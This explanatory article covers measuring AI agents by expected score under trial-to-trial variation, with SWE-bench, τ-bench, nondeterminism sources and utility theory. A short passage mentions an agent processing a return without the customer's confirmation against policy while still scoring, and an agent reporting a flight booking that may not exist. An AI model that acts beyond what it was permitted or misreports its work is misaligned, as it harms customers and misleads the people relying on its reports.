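# Measuring AI agents by expected score when results vary from trial to trial

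## Agents, tasks, trials and scores

An AI agent is a language model plus a program, called the scaffold or harness, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a stated way of judging each result. An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so its performance on that task is a distribution of results, and each attempt is one draw from it. The expected score is the average score over all the results the agent could produce, weighted by their probabilities. As Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, most evaluators run an agent once on each task and report the average score across tasks. Those averages guide decisions about which models to deploy.

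### One task from start to score

A task is one problem with a fixed starting state and a stated way of judging the result. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 such problems from the public histories of 12 Python projects. Each task starts from a snapshot of a project's code and the text of an issue, typically a bug report or feature request. OpenAI later released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had vetted for clear specifications and valid tests, according to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025).

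One of these tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the task is to add a method that lets programmers loop over the pages directly. *Paginator just implement the __iter__ function*, a request by the Django user mlhamel on the project's public tracker, proposed this method with three lines of code. One contributor closed the request because the need seemed too rare, and another reopened it about nine years later.

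Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus gave the task to an agent that combined Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, with their own minimal scaffold. Each attempt by one agent at one task is a trial. The trial begins when the scaffold sends the model instructions and the text of the issue. The model writes reasoning and then a tool call, here a shell command that searches Django's code. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the trial ends. The complete record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs is the trajectory.

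The result is a patch, a file listing the changes to the code. A grader, which can be a test, program, model or person, then applies a scoring function, the rule that assigns a number to the outcome. For SWE-bench, the grader is a program that applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of those tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. Most of the others check that older features still work. The trial scores 1 if the patch applies and every test passes, and 0 otherwise.

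Bjarnason and colleagues show two trials of the Django task with the same model, scaffold, issue and code. In one, the agent named a specific file in its first search. The file was the right one, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and the trial scored 0. In the other, the agent searched the whole surrounding directory, examined more of the code, put the method in the right place and scored 1.

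The outcome of a trial is everything it leaves behind that matters to the evaluator, including side effects and cost, and a scoring function usually captures only part of this. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which agents serve the customers of a simulated shop and a simulated airline. In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and if she can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her the most money. The agent uses tools to read and change the shop's database. It scores 1 if the return of the bottle is the only change in the final database and its messages to her contain two particular amounts of money, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could process the return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still score 1. Because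 the rule checks the database, though, an agent can't score 1 just by claiming to have processed the return. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a successful flight booking when the database may contain no reservation.

Scores can also fall between 0 and 1. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to make scientific programs run faster and scores each final program by the fraction of running time it saves. A correct program that cuts running time from 100 seconds to 40 scores 0.60, while a program that gives wrong output scores 0 however fast it is.

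### Why a second trial can end differently

The most familiar cause of variation between trials is sampling. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input gives the same text every time.

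Yet both Django trials ran at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this kind of variation to arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical change can swap their order.

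To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000. At token 103, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Evaluators who run a model on their own hardware can use this method, but those who use the model through a company's servers usually can't.

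Setting the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness can also change how well the agent performs. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

Even if the model's text were repeatable, the tools might not be. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, lists timeouts, slow page loads and intermittent server errors among the causes of variation. *AgentRewind* (2026) adds file-system timing. Coding agents work inside containers, which are isolated environments with a fixed allowance of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that a momentary spike in memory use can kill a container in which the agent would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates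 shifted with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, though they did not measure this effect. In *τ-bench*, by contrast, the tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always returns the same answer.

The randomness in *τ-bench* comes from the conversation, in which a second language model plays the customer by following a hidden instruction. Yao and colleagues ran this model at temperature 1.0 and the agent at 0, so Mei Davis may phrase her request differently in each trial. Some of this variation is a fair test, since real customers vary too, but a simulated customer can also make the task impossible by inventing a detail or contradicting the instruction. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to *τ-bench*, reports such critical errors at rates of 12% in the retail tasks and 13% in the airline tasks. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge*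 (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, found them in only 4 of 194 conversations, so the error rate seems to depend heavily on how the designers write the tasks and which model plays the customer.

The choice of model to play the user also affects the agent's average score, because it changes the test conditions. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent earned an average reward from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. Even under fixed conditions, chance differences between trials scatter results around the average. Averaging over more trials reduces the effect of this scatter, but not the effect of the chosen conditions.

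Finally, the grader can vary. A language model grader may judge the same trajectory differently on a second reading. When *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) graded fixed trajectories repeatedly, success rates changed by a little under two percentage points at most. Programs that measure speed also give varying results, because the same code's running time changes from run to run.

### How a small difference grows

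Most of these disturbances are tiny, but they matter because a model computes each token from all the text before it, including its own earlier output. Once two trials differ by one token, the probabilities for every later token differ too. Eventually the agent makes different tool calls in the two trials, and from then on it works from different information.

The two Django trials were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, the model wrote in one trial that it would search for the Paginator class and in the other that it would check the Django source code. It then searched one file in the first trial and a directory in the second. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the trials' opposite results to that difference in phrasing. That's plausible, but a single pair of trajectories can't establish it, since the trials also differed in many later choices, any of which might have been decisive.

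The evidence that trials separate early is much stronger. Across the agents in the same study, trials typically separated within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview on the minimal scaffold, the median point of separation was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, so removing the sampling delayed the split but didn't prevent it. Even a small chance of separating at each token makes early separation likely. If two matching trials have a 1% chance of separating at each new token, the chance that they still match is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ after 100 tokens and below 0.01 after 500.

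Trials can take different paths and still reach the same result. Whether they do depends partly on how many consequential decisions the task contains. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, reports the largest differences between trials on complex tasks that span several applications and the smallest on simple operations in a single application. Some decisions also matter more than others. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) asked a company's document-search agent 739 questions ten times each, and most of the divergence between trials began when the agent planned what to retrieve.

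In some trials, however, the score depends on chance in the agent's final step. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that diagnose simulated patients. The researchers kept the history of questions and test results fixed and had the model repeatedly produce only the final diagnosis. Depending on the model, 17% to 34% of the histories produced substantial shares of both right and wrong diagnoses. The researchers had picked patients on whom the agents' results were mixed, so such histories are presumably less common among patients in general.

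### Expected value and variance

Take a coin that scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its expected value is each possible score times its probability, added up: $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. No toss ever scores 0.5; the number describes the average over a very long series of tosses. In general, if a trial can produce scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the expected score is

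$$E[S] = \sum_i p_i s_i.$$

Variance measures how far scores tend to fall from that average. It is the expected value of the squared distance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \sum_i p_i \,(s_i - E[S])^2.$$

Each coin toss differs from the average by 0.5, so the variance is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which puts it on the same scale as the scores. Here it is 0.5.

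On a pass-or-fail task scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 if $p = 0.9$, and at its maximum of 0.25 if $p = 0.5$. An agent's expected score is therefore hardest to estimate precisely on tasks it solves about half the time.

### Trials, runs and single-run scores

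A run is one pass over a whole benchmark, with one trial per task, and a single-run score is the average score from that pass. Usage varies. Bjarnason and colleagues often use "run" for a single trial, and Anthropic uses "outcome" only for the final state of the environment. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu and colleagues report single-run scores as their main results, averaging each agent's scores from one attempt at each of the 32 tasks. They warn that one run is not enough to rank agents whose scores are a few points apart.

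If an agent solves one task in a two-task benchmark with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, its expected score is $(0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70$. If the trials are independent, the agent solves both tasks in a run with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, neither with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, and exactly one with the remaining probability of 0.50.

| Single-run score | Probability |
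|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.0 | 0.05 |

These average 0.70, but no single run can score 0.70. Two runs can also both score 0.5 while solving different tasks. With hundreds of tasks, lucky and unlucky trials partly cancel, so single-run scores vary much less, though still enough to affect comparisons between similar agents.

Within-task variance is the spread between one agent's trials at one task. In the example, it is 0.09 for the easier task and 0.25 for the harder one. Between-task variance is the spread of the agent's expected scores across tasks, which are 0.9 and 0.5 here. Repeating the trials averages out within-task variance but not between-task variance, because the tasks still differ in difficulty.

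When every score is 0 or 1 and all tasks count equally, the expected benchmark score is called pass@1, which is the probability that one trial succeeds, averaged over tasks. As Bjarnason and colleagues complain, many papers report a single-run score as pass@1, although it is only an estimate based on one trial per task.

### Two agents

Suppose that two agents attempt a task on which scores range from 0 to 1. Agent A scores 0.60 in every trial. Agent B scores 1 with probability 0.65 and 0 otherwise. Their expected scores are

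$$E[S_A] = 1 \times 0.60 = 0.60, \qquad E[S_B] = 0.65 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 0 = 0.65.$$

Agent A partly succeeds at the task in every trial, while agent B either does it perfectly or fails completely. B's expected score is 0.05 higher. Is B the better agent?

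## The expected score as a measure of performance

B is the better agent if a trial that scores 0.60 is 60% as useful to the evaluator as a perfect one, but A is better if such a trial is nearly as useful as a perfect one. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, shows how to calculate which agent is better from how useful each result is. It also gives an argument for ranking agents by an average rather than by their median or worst trial.

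### Where the utility function comes from

A definition from 1995 separates the agent from the standard used to judge it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe an agent by a function $f$ that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns its next action. An environment $E$ consists of a starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives. Together, $f$ and $E$ generate a history of states, $\mathrm{effects}(f, E)$. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each possible history, and the value of the agent in that environment is

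$$V(f, E) = U(\mathrm{effects}(f, E)).$$

Usually the agent will face one of many environments. If $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of them and $p(E)$ is the probability of each, the agent's value is

$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(f, E).$$

Here $E$ stands for an environment, not for an expectation. The utility function $U$ lies outside both the agent and the environment. It defines the problem the designer wants to solve, and the agent need not represent it. In a chess tournament, for example, $U$ might count points, so a program would get no points for finding the perfect move after its clock had run out.

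A benchmark's scoring function serves as $U$. Because $U$ applies to the whole history, it can reflect side effects and time as well as the final result. Russell and Subramanian assume for simplicity that each environment is deterministic. Their definition still fits agents that vary from trial to trial if each $E$ is a task together with one possible outcome of every chance event, including the model's sampling. The probabilities $p(E)$ then combine the probabilities of the chance outcomes with the task weights. The task weights are chosen separately and also affect rankings. In the earlier two-task example, each task had a weight of 0.5.

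One of Russell and Subramanian's own examples is a program with three decision rules, which it runs in order until a deadline arrives. The first rule takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and the program then acts on the best rule it has completed. Before second 2 it has completed nothing. Between seconds 2 and 7 it has the first rule, and after second 7 it has the second. The third can't finish in time. The program's value is

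$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

A program that ran only the third rule would finish in time with probability 0.3, so its value would be $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Although the third rule is the best, it makes a worse program because the program's value also depends on meeting the deadline.

All this defines an agent's value as an expectation without arguing for it. The usual argument comes from a theorem about preferences.

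### Four conditions on preferences

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions must rank lotteries by expected utility. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. To an evaluator, an agent about to attempt a task is a lottery. Agent B, for instance, has a 0.65 chance of a perfect result and a 0.35 chance of a worthless one. The notation $L_1 \succeq L_2$ means that the evaluator considers $L_1$ at least as good as $L_2$, and $L_1 \sim L_2$ means that the evaluator is indifferent between them.

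The first condition, completeness, is that for any two lotteries, either $L_1 \succeq L_2$ or $L_2 \succeq L_1$. The textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defends it by arguing that anyone who has to act prefers one option, at least implicitly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers disagree, because they think rationality constrains the judgements a person has but doesn't require a judgement about every pair. For example, a company that must deploy one of two agents may choose one without any view on which is better.

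Transitivity means that if $L_1 \succeq L_2$ and $L_2 \succeq L_3$, then $L_1 \succeq L_3$. An evaluator who preferred agent X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would be open to what decision theorists call a money pump. Starting with X, the evaluator would pay a small fee to switch to Z, another to switch to Y, and a third to return to X.

Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries with $L_1 \succeq L_2 \succeq L_3$, there is some probability $p$ at which the evaluator is indifferent between $L_2$ and a gamble that gives $L_1$ with probability $p$ and $L_3$ otherwise. This excludes outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is acceptable. A company that lets an agent change its records at all has accepted some chance of losing them, though an evaluator might object that no chance of deleting a customer's records is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar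 objection with the example of people who say they would never risk death for $10 but would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

The most disputed condition is independence. For any third lottery $L_3$ and any $p$ above 0 and up to 1,

$$L_1 \succeq L_2 \iff \{L_1, p;\; L_3, 1-p\} \succeq \{L_2, p;\; L_3, 1-p\}.$$

Suppose a company sends a random 40% of its requests to agent C and is choosing between agents A and B for the rest. C handles the same share of requests either way, so it should not affect the choice. If the company would prefer A to B for all of its requests, it should also prefer A for the remaining 60%.

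### What the theorem yields

If an evaluator's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that the evaluator prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an outcome of the lottery and $p_i$ its probability. The converse also holds: anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets the four conditions.

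The proof contains a method for measuring utility. The best possible outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome $x$ in between, the evaluator compares getting $x$ for certain with a gamble that yields either the best outcome or the worst. The utility $u(x)$ is the probability of the best outcome at which the evaluator is indifferent between the two. Replacing each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble leaves only the best and worst outcomes. Independence allows this, because swapping one part of a lottery for something equally good leaves the lottery equally good. The chance of the best outcome is then $\sum_i p_i u(x_i)$, the lottery's expected utility. The evaluator prefers a greater chance of the best outcome, and therefore prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

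To choose between agents A and B, an evaluator must decide what chance of a perfect result, with a worthless result as the alternative, is as good as a certain 0.60. Agent B has a 0.65 chance of a perfect result, so an evaluator who sets the equivalent chance at 0.60 should choose B, and one who sets it at 0.70 should choose A. Neither the theorem nor the benchmark's scoring function determines this equivalent chance. The scoring function may have assigned 0.60 only because an agent passed six tests out of ten.

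On a single pass-or-fail task, there are only two outcomes, so every utility function that assigns a higher value to a pass than to a fail ranks agents by their probability of passing. The choice of utility function can change the ranking when scores can fall between 0 and 1, or when passes on different tasks are worth different amounts.

The choice of 0 and 1 as the endpoints was arbitrary. If $u$ represents an evaluator's preferences, so does $a u + b$ for any positive number $a$ and any number $b$, and no other function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure with different units and zero points. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expected scores of A and B become 3.4 and 3.6. B still leads, but by 6% of A's score instead of 8%, so a claim that one agent is "8% better" depends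 on where the scale starts.

Other changes of scale can alter the ranking of agents, even if they keep every outcome in the same order. Suppose that one agent scores 2 or 4 and another scores 0 or 5, with equal probability in each case. Their expected scores are 3 and 2.5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged but lifts the second agent's expected score to 5, which puts it ahead of the first. A scoring function used to rank agents by expected score must therefore put results in the right order, and the distances between its values must match the evaluator's preferences.

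### The argument applied to running times

*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) applies this reasoning to comparing programs that always return correct answers but take varying amounts of time, such as SAT solvers, which determine whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Average running time, the obvious measure, can favor a program that most people would not choose. Suppose one program solves 99 of 100 problems in a second each and runs for ten days on the last without finishing, while another runs for ten days on each of the 100 and solves none. Most people would prefer the first program, but its average running time could still be worse, since the unfinished problem might take it another century.

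People stop a program that takes too long. Graham and colleagues model this with a captime $\kappa$, the time when the user gives up, which may be uncertain. Four of their six axioms closely follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, and the other two are specific to running times. Under eagerness, a program that always takes time $t$ is at least as good as one that never takes less. Under relevance, a program that certainly finishes before the captime is strictly better than one that certainly doesn't.

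They use these axioms to derive a utility function $p(t, \kappa)$ for a run that takes time $t$. The user is indifferent between that run and a gamble that gives an immediate solution with probability $p(t, \kappa)$ and no solution otherwise. The user prefers the program with the highest expected value of $p$, and $p$ is unique apart from its scale and zero point. It equals 1 at $t = 0$, never rises as $t$ grows, stays above 0 before the captime and is 0 from then on. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions alone do not limit the shape of a utility function in these ways.

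Suppose that a solution is worth $10, computing costs $1 an hour, and the user gives up after 5 hours. In dollars, a solution after $t$ hours is worth $10 - t$ and a failure costs 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the utility of a solution is

$$p(t, 5) = \frac{15 - t}{15}.$$

A solution after 2 hours has a utility of 0.87, one just before the captime has a utility of about 0.67, and a failure has a utility of 0. If a solution were worth nothing, the formula would become $(5 - t)/5$, and a solution just before the captime would be hardly better than a failure. The common practice of averaging capped running times amounts to assuming that a solution is worth nothing. Graham and colleagues call this implication ridiculous, since no one would run the program if the answer had no value.

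The utility function can also be based on how people will use the program. If all solutions found before the deadline are equally good, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time up to $\kappa_0$, then the utility of a solution at time $t$ is the probability that the deadline has not yet passed, $1 - t/\kappa_0$. If the user knows only that the average deadline is $\kappa_0$, Graham and colleagues recommend $e^{-t/\kappa_0}$, which comes from the deadline distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions.

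The choice of utility function affects which program wins. Graham and colleagues compared 972 configurations of one SAT solver on 20,118 problems under four utility functions. The best configuration under one function sometimes kept over 99% of the achievable utility under another, and sometimes only 63%. They also rescored one track of the 2021 International SAT Competition with several utility functions, and each produced a different top three. The axioms don't determine which ranking to use, because each is correct for users with the corresponding preferences.

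A utility function with an upper and lower limit also makes the expectation easier to estimate. A rare run of a thousand years can dominate an average running time, but it barely affects an expected utility. Graham and colleagues prove that an estimate will be within $\epsilon$ of the true expected utility with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after

$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{2-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

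runs, each of which the tester can stop once its utility has fallen to $\epsilon/2$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 666 runs. With the utility function $e^{-t/\kappa_0}$ and an average deadline of one minute, the tester can stop each run after about three minutes, even if the program's average running time is infinite.

Graham and colleagues defend the independence axiom by arguing that people often violate it to avoid a terrible outcome, but that someone who runs a SAT solver can always stop it and so never has to accept a large loss. This defence only partly applies to AI agents, because stopping an agent limits its running cost but doesn't restore a file it has already deleted.

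### Axioms for rankings

*Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) starts from weaker assumptions. It treats a performance as a probability measure $P$ on the set $\Omega$ of possible outcomes, and a score as a number computed from that measure. An agent that always scores 0.60 and an agent that scores 1 with probability 0.60 and 0 otherwise therefore have different performances but the same expected score.

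Two functions turn a performance into a ranking score. Satisfaction, $S$, gives each outcome a number for how well it fulfils the task, and Piérard and colleagues consider a task ill-defined without $S$. Importance, $I$, gives each outcome a weight of 0 or more that reflects what matters in a particular application. Importance is not part of their three axioms, which concern rankings in general.

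1. The ranking must come from an order on performances in which comparisons are transitive, though some pairs may be incomparable. Adding or removing a competitor then can't change the relative order of the others.
2. If one agent's satisfaction is certain to be at most some value $s$, and another's is certain to be at least $s$, the first agent can't rank above the second.
3. Combining agents can't produce a performance better than the best of them or worse than the worst. The main case is a hybrid that picks one of the agents at random for each task.

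For such random hybrids, Piérard and colleagues prove that every score of the following form satisfies the axioms:

$$R_I(P) = \frac{E_P[IS]}{E_P[I]}.$$

The numerator is the expected product of importance and satisfaction, and the denominator is the expected importance. If every outcome is equally important, $R_I$ is the expected satisfaction, which is the ordinary expected score. Otherwise, it is the expected satisfaction of the outcomes that remain after a filter keeps each one with a probability proportional to its importance.

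Suppose two agents each review 100 code changes, 40 of which contain a bug. A correct verdict has a satisfaction of 1 and a wrong one 0.

| | Cautious agent | Eager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs flagged | 8 | 35 |
| Sound changes flagged | 2 | 15 |
| Bugs missed | 32 | 5 |
| Sound changes passed | 58 | 45 |
| Score if all verdicts matter equally | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Score if only flags matter | 0.80 | 0.70 |

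When all changes have equal importance, the score is the accuracy, and the eager agent scores higher. A team that cares only about false alarms can set the importance of flagged changes to 1 and of all others to 0, which makes the score the precision. For the cautious agent, $E[IS] = 0.08$ and $E[I] = 0.10$, so its score is 0.80, which is higher than the eager agent's.

The second ranking satisfies all three of Piérard and colleagues' axioms but violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Suppose the team sends half its changes to a third, careless agent, which flags 50 in every 100, and 10 of those flags are correct. Paired with the cautious agent, it gives 18 correct flags out of 60, a precision of 0.30. Paired with the eager agent, it gives 45 out of 100, a precision of 0.45. The eager agent's pair now ranks higher, which reverses the original ranking, although the careless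 agent's share is the same in both pairs. This happens because precision divides by the number of flags, so an agent that flags more changes has more weight in the combined score.

The axioms are also weaker in that they don't require every pair of performances to be comparable and include nothing like continuity. Ranking agents by their worst possible score satisfies all three axioms and puts A ahead of B, with 0.60 against 0. Ranking them by their median score also satisfies all three but puts B ahead, with 1 against 0.60. Piérard and colleagues' theory therefore doesn't single out the expected score. Its main use is to reject measures that fail even minimal conditions. For example, the Matthews correlation coefficient, a common measure for yes-or-no classification, fails the third axiom even if the share of positive cases is fixed.

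### Evaluators who dislike risk

Many evaluators would choose A because it is predictable. Expected-utility theory can represent this with a concave utility function, one in which each further gain in score adds less utility than the last. With $u(s) = \sqrt{s}$,

$$EU(A) = \sqrt{0.60} \approx 0.775, \qquad EU(B) = 0.65 \times \sqrt{1} + 0.35 \times \sqrt{0} = 0.65.$$

A now leads. An evaluator with this utility function would consider B no better than an agent that always scored $0.65^2 \approx 0.42$.

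*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) gives a similar example for search algorithms. The choice is between a certain solution in 55 moves and a coin flip between 10 moves and 90. The coin flip has the better average, 50 moves. But if 10 moves are worth 1, 55 are worth 0.6 and 90 are worth 0, the coin flip has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the certain solution is better. Someone desperate for a short solution might value 55 moves at only 0.1, and should then take the coin flip.

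Critics reply that a concave function doesn't distinguish between two reasons for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first cup but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected-utility theory must assign both the same concave function, although the second person values every cup equally.

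Both reasons apply to agents. A program that is 60% complete may already do most of what its users need, or an evaluator may dislike unpredictable results. Which reason applies matters when an agent will do many tasks. Suppose that A and B each do 1,000 independent tasks and that only the total score matters. A scores exactly 600. B's expected total is 650 with a standard deviation of about 15, so the chance that it falls below 600 is roughly 1 in 2,000. An evaluator who preferred A because B was risky on each task now has little reason to, since B's total carries very little risk. But if partial results are worth more than their scores suggest, A is better on every task and repetition doesn't change that. Repetition also gives little protection if B's failures tend to happen together, or if a single failure could be ruinous.

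### Preferences that violate independence

Some preferences don't fit any utility function. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known examples in 1953. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a version in which people choose between options W and X, then between Y and Z.

| | Probability 0.89 | Probability 0.10 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
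| X | $1 million | $2.5 million | $0 |
| Y | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Z | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer W to X, because W is certain, and Z to Y, because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is much larger. In each pair the first column is identical, so under independence it should not matter. Without that column, W is the same as Y and X is the same as Z. A preference for W over X requires

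$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$2.5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(\$0),$$

and a preference for Z over Y requires the opposite inequality. No utility function satisfies both.

A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book on the subject, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, distinguishes three responses. One can call the preferences irrational, describe the outcomes in more detail until they fit the theory, or reject the theory. Buchak rejects it. In her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, a person has a risk function $r$ as well as a utility function. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. The value of a lottery is

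$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i \text{ or better})\big)\,\big(u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big).$$

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r(p)$ of the chance $p$ of getting at least that much. If $r(p) = p$, the result is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, unlikely improvements count for less. With $r(p) = p^2$ and utility equal to money in millions, W is worth 1 and X is worth $0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.10^2 \times 1.5 = 0.995$, so W is preferred. Y is worth $0.11^2 = 0.012$ and Z is worth $0.10^2 \times 2.5 = 0.025$, so Z is preferred. Expected utility can't represent these preferences. For the two agents, A is worth 0.60 and B is worth $0.65^2 = 0.42$, even though the utility function is a straight line.

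Some defenders of expected utility describe the $0 in X as "$0 and regret", since the person could have had a million for certain. This makes the preferences consistent with the theory, but enough such descriptions would make any choice consistent with it. Other defenders argue that people who violate independence can make a plan and then refuse to follow it, or turn down free information. Buchak has contested these charges, and in *Replies to Commentators* (2017) she answers further criticism of how her theory handles the Allais preferences and Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

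The case for independence seems stronger when comparing agents than when a person makes a once-in-a-lifetime choice. A company that uses an agent thousands of times has no guaranteed million that it could regret giving up, and independence lets it judge the agent on one group of tasks without knowing what happens on the others. But an organisation that will use an agent only once, for something important, may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. It should then state its risk function as openly as its scoring function.

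### Worst cases and penalties for variance

Other measures are based on the bad results. The simplest is the worst score an agent can get. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is less extreme: it is the average score over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trials. Agent A's CVaR is 0.60 at every $\alpha$. B fails in 35% of trials, so its CVaR is 0 for any $\alpha$ up to 0.35. The worst half of B's trials includes all of these failures, and the other 15% of trials score 1, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is $0.15/0.5 = 0.30$. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR covers all trials and equals the expected score, which is 0.65 for B. A has the higher CVaR whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.875.

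CVaR measures how badly the agent does in its worst trials. That is worth knowing, but CVaR discards most of the information about performance. At $\alpha = 0.1$, any agent that fails a pass-or-fail task at least a tenth of the time gets 0, so an agent that succeeds in 90% of trials ties with one that succeeds in 10%. CVaR is also a special case of Buchak's formula, with a risk function that ignores the best outcomes, and it violates independence for the same reason. An evaluator can report it beside the expected score, as with measures of consistency such as pass^k. An evaluator concerned about a specific kind of harm can instead give that outcome a very low utility, which sets how much the error counts against the agent's successes.

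Subtracting a penalty for variance from the average score is more hazardous. Suppose that the penalty is twice the variance, and compare an agent that always scores 0 with one that scores 1 in a tenth of its trials and 0 otherwise. The second agent has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so

$$0.1 - 2 \times 0.09 = -0.08.$$

The first agent's score has a mean and variance of 0, and the agent wins with a value of 0, even though the second agent never does worse and sometimes does better. This ranking also breaks Piérard and colleagues' second axiom, since the first agent's score is certain to be at most 0 and the second's at least 0.

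Nor does the failure need such an unreliable agent. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ gets

$$p - \lambda p(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever $p < 1 - 1/\lambda$. If $\lambda = 2$, every agent that succeeds sometimes but in fewer than half its trials ranks below one that never succeeds. On pass-or-fail tasks a variance penalty with a weight of 1 or less avoids this result. A penalty on the standard deviation doesn't, whatever its weight, because at low success rates the standard deviation is much larger than the mean. With a weight of only 0.5, the agent that succeeds a tenth of the time gets $0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = -0.05$.

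An increasing concave utility function penalises spread without this defect. With $u(s) = s - s^2/2$, which rises all the way from 0 to 1, an agent with mean score $m$ and variance $v$ has an expected utility of

$$m - \frac{m^2}{2} - \frac{v}{2}.$$

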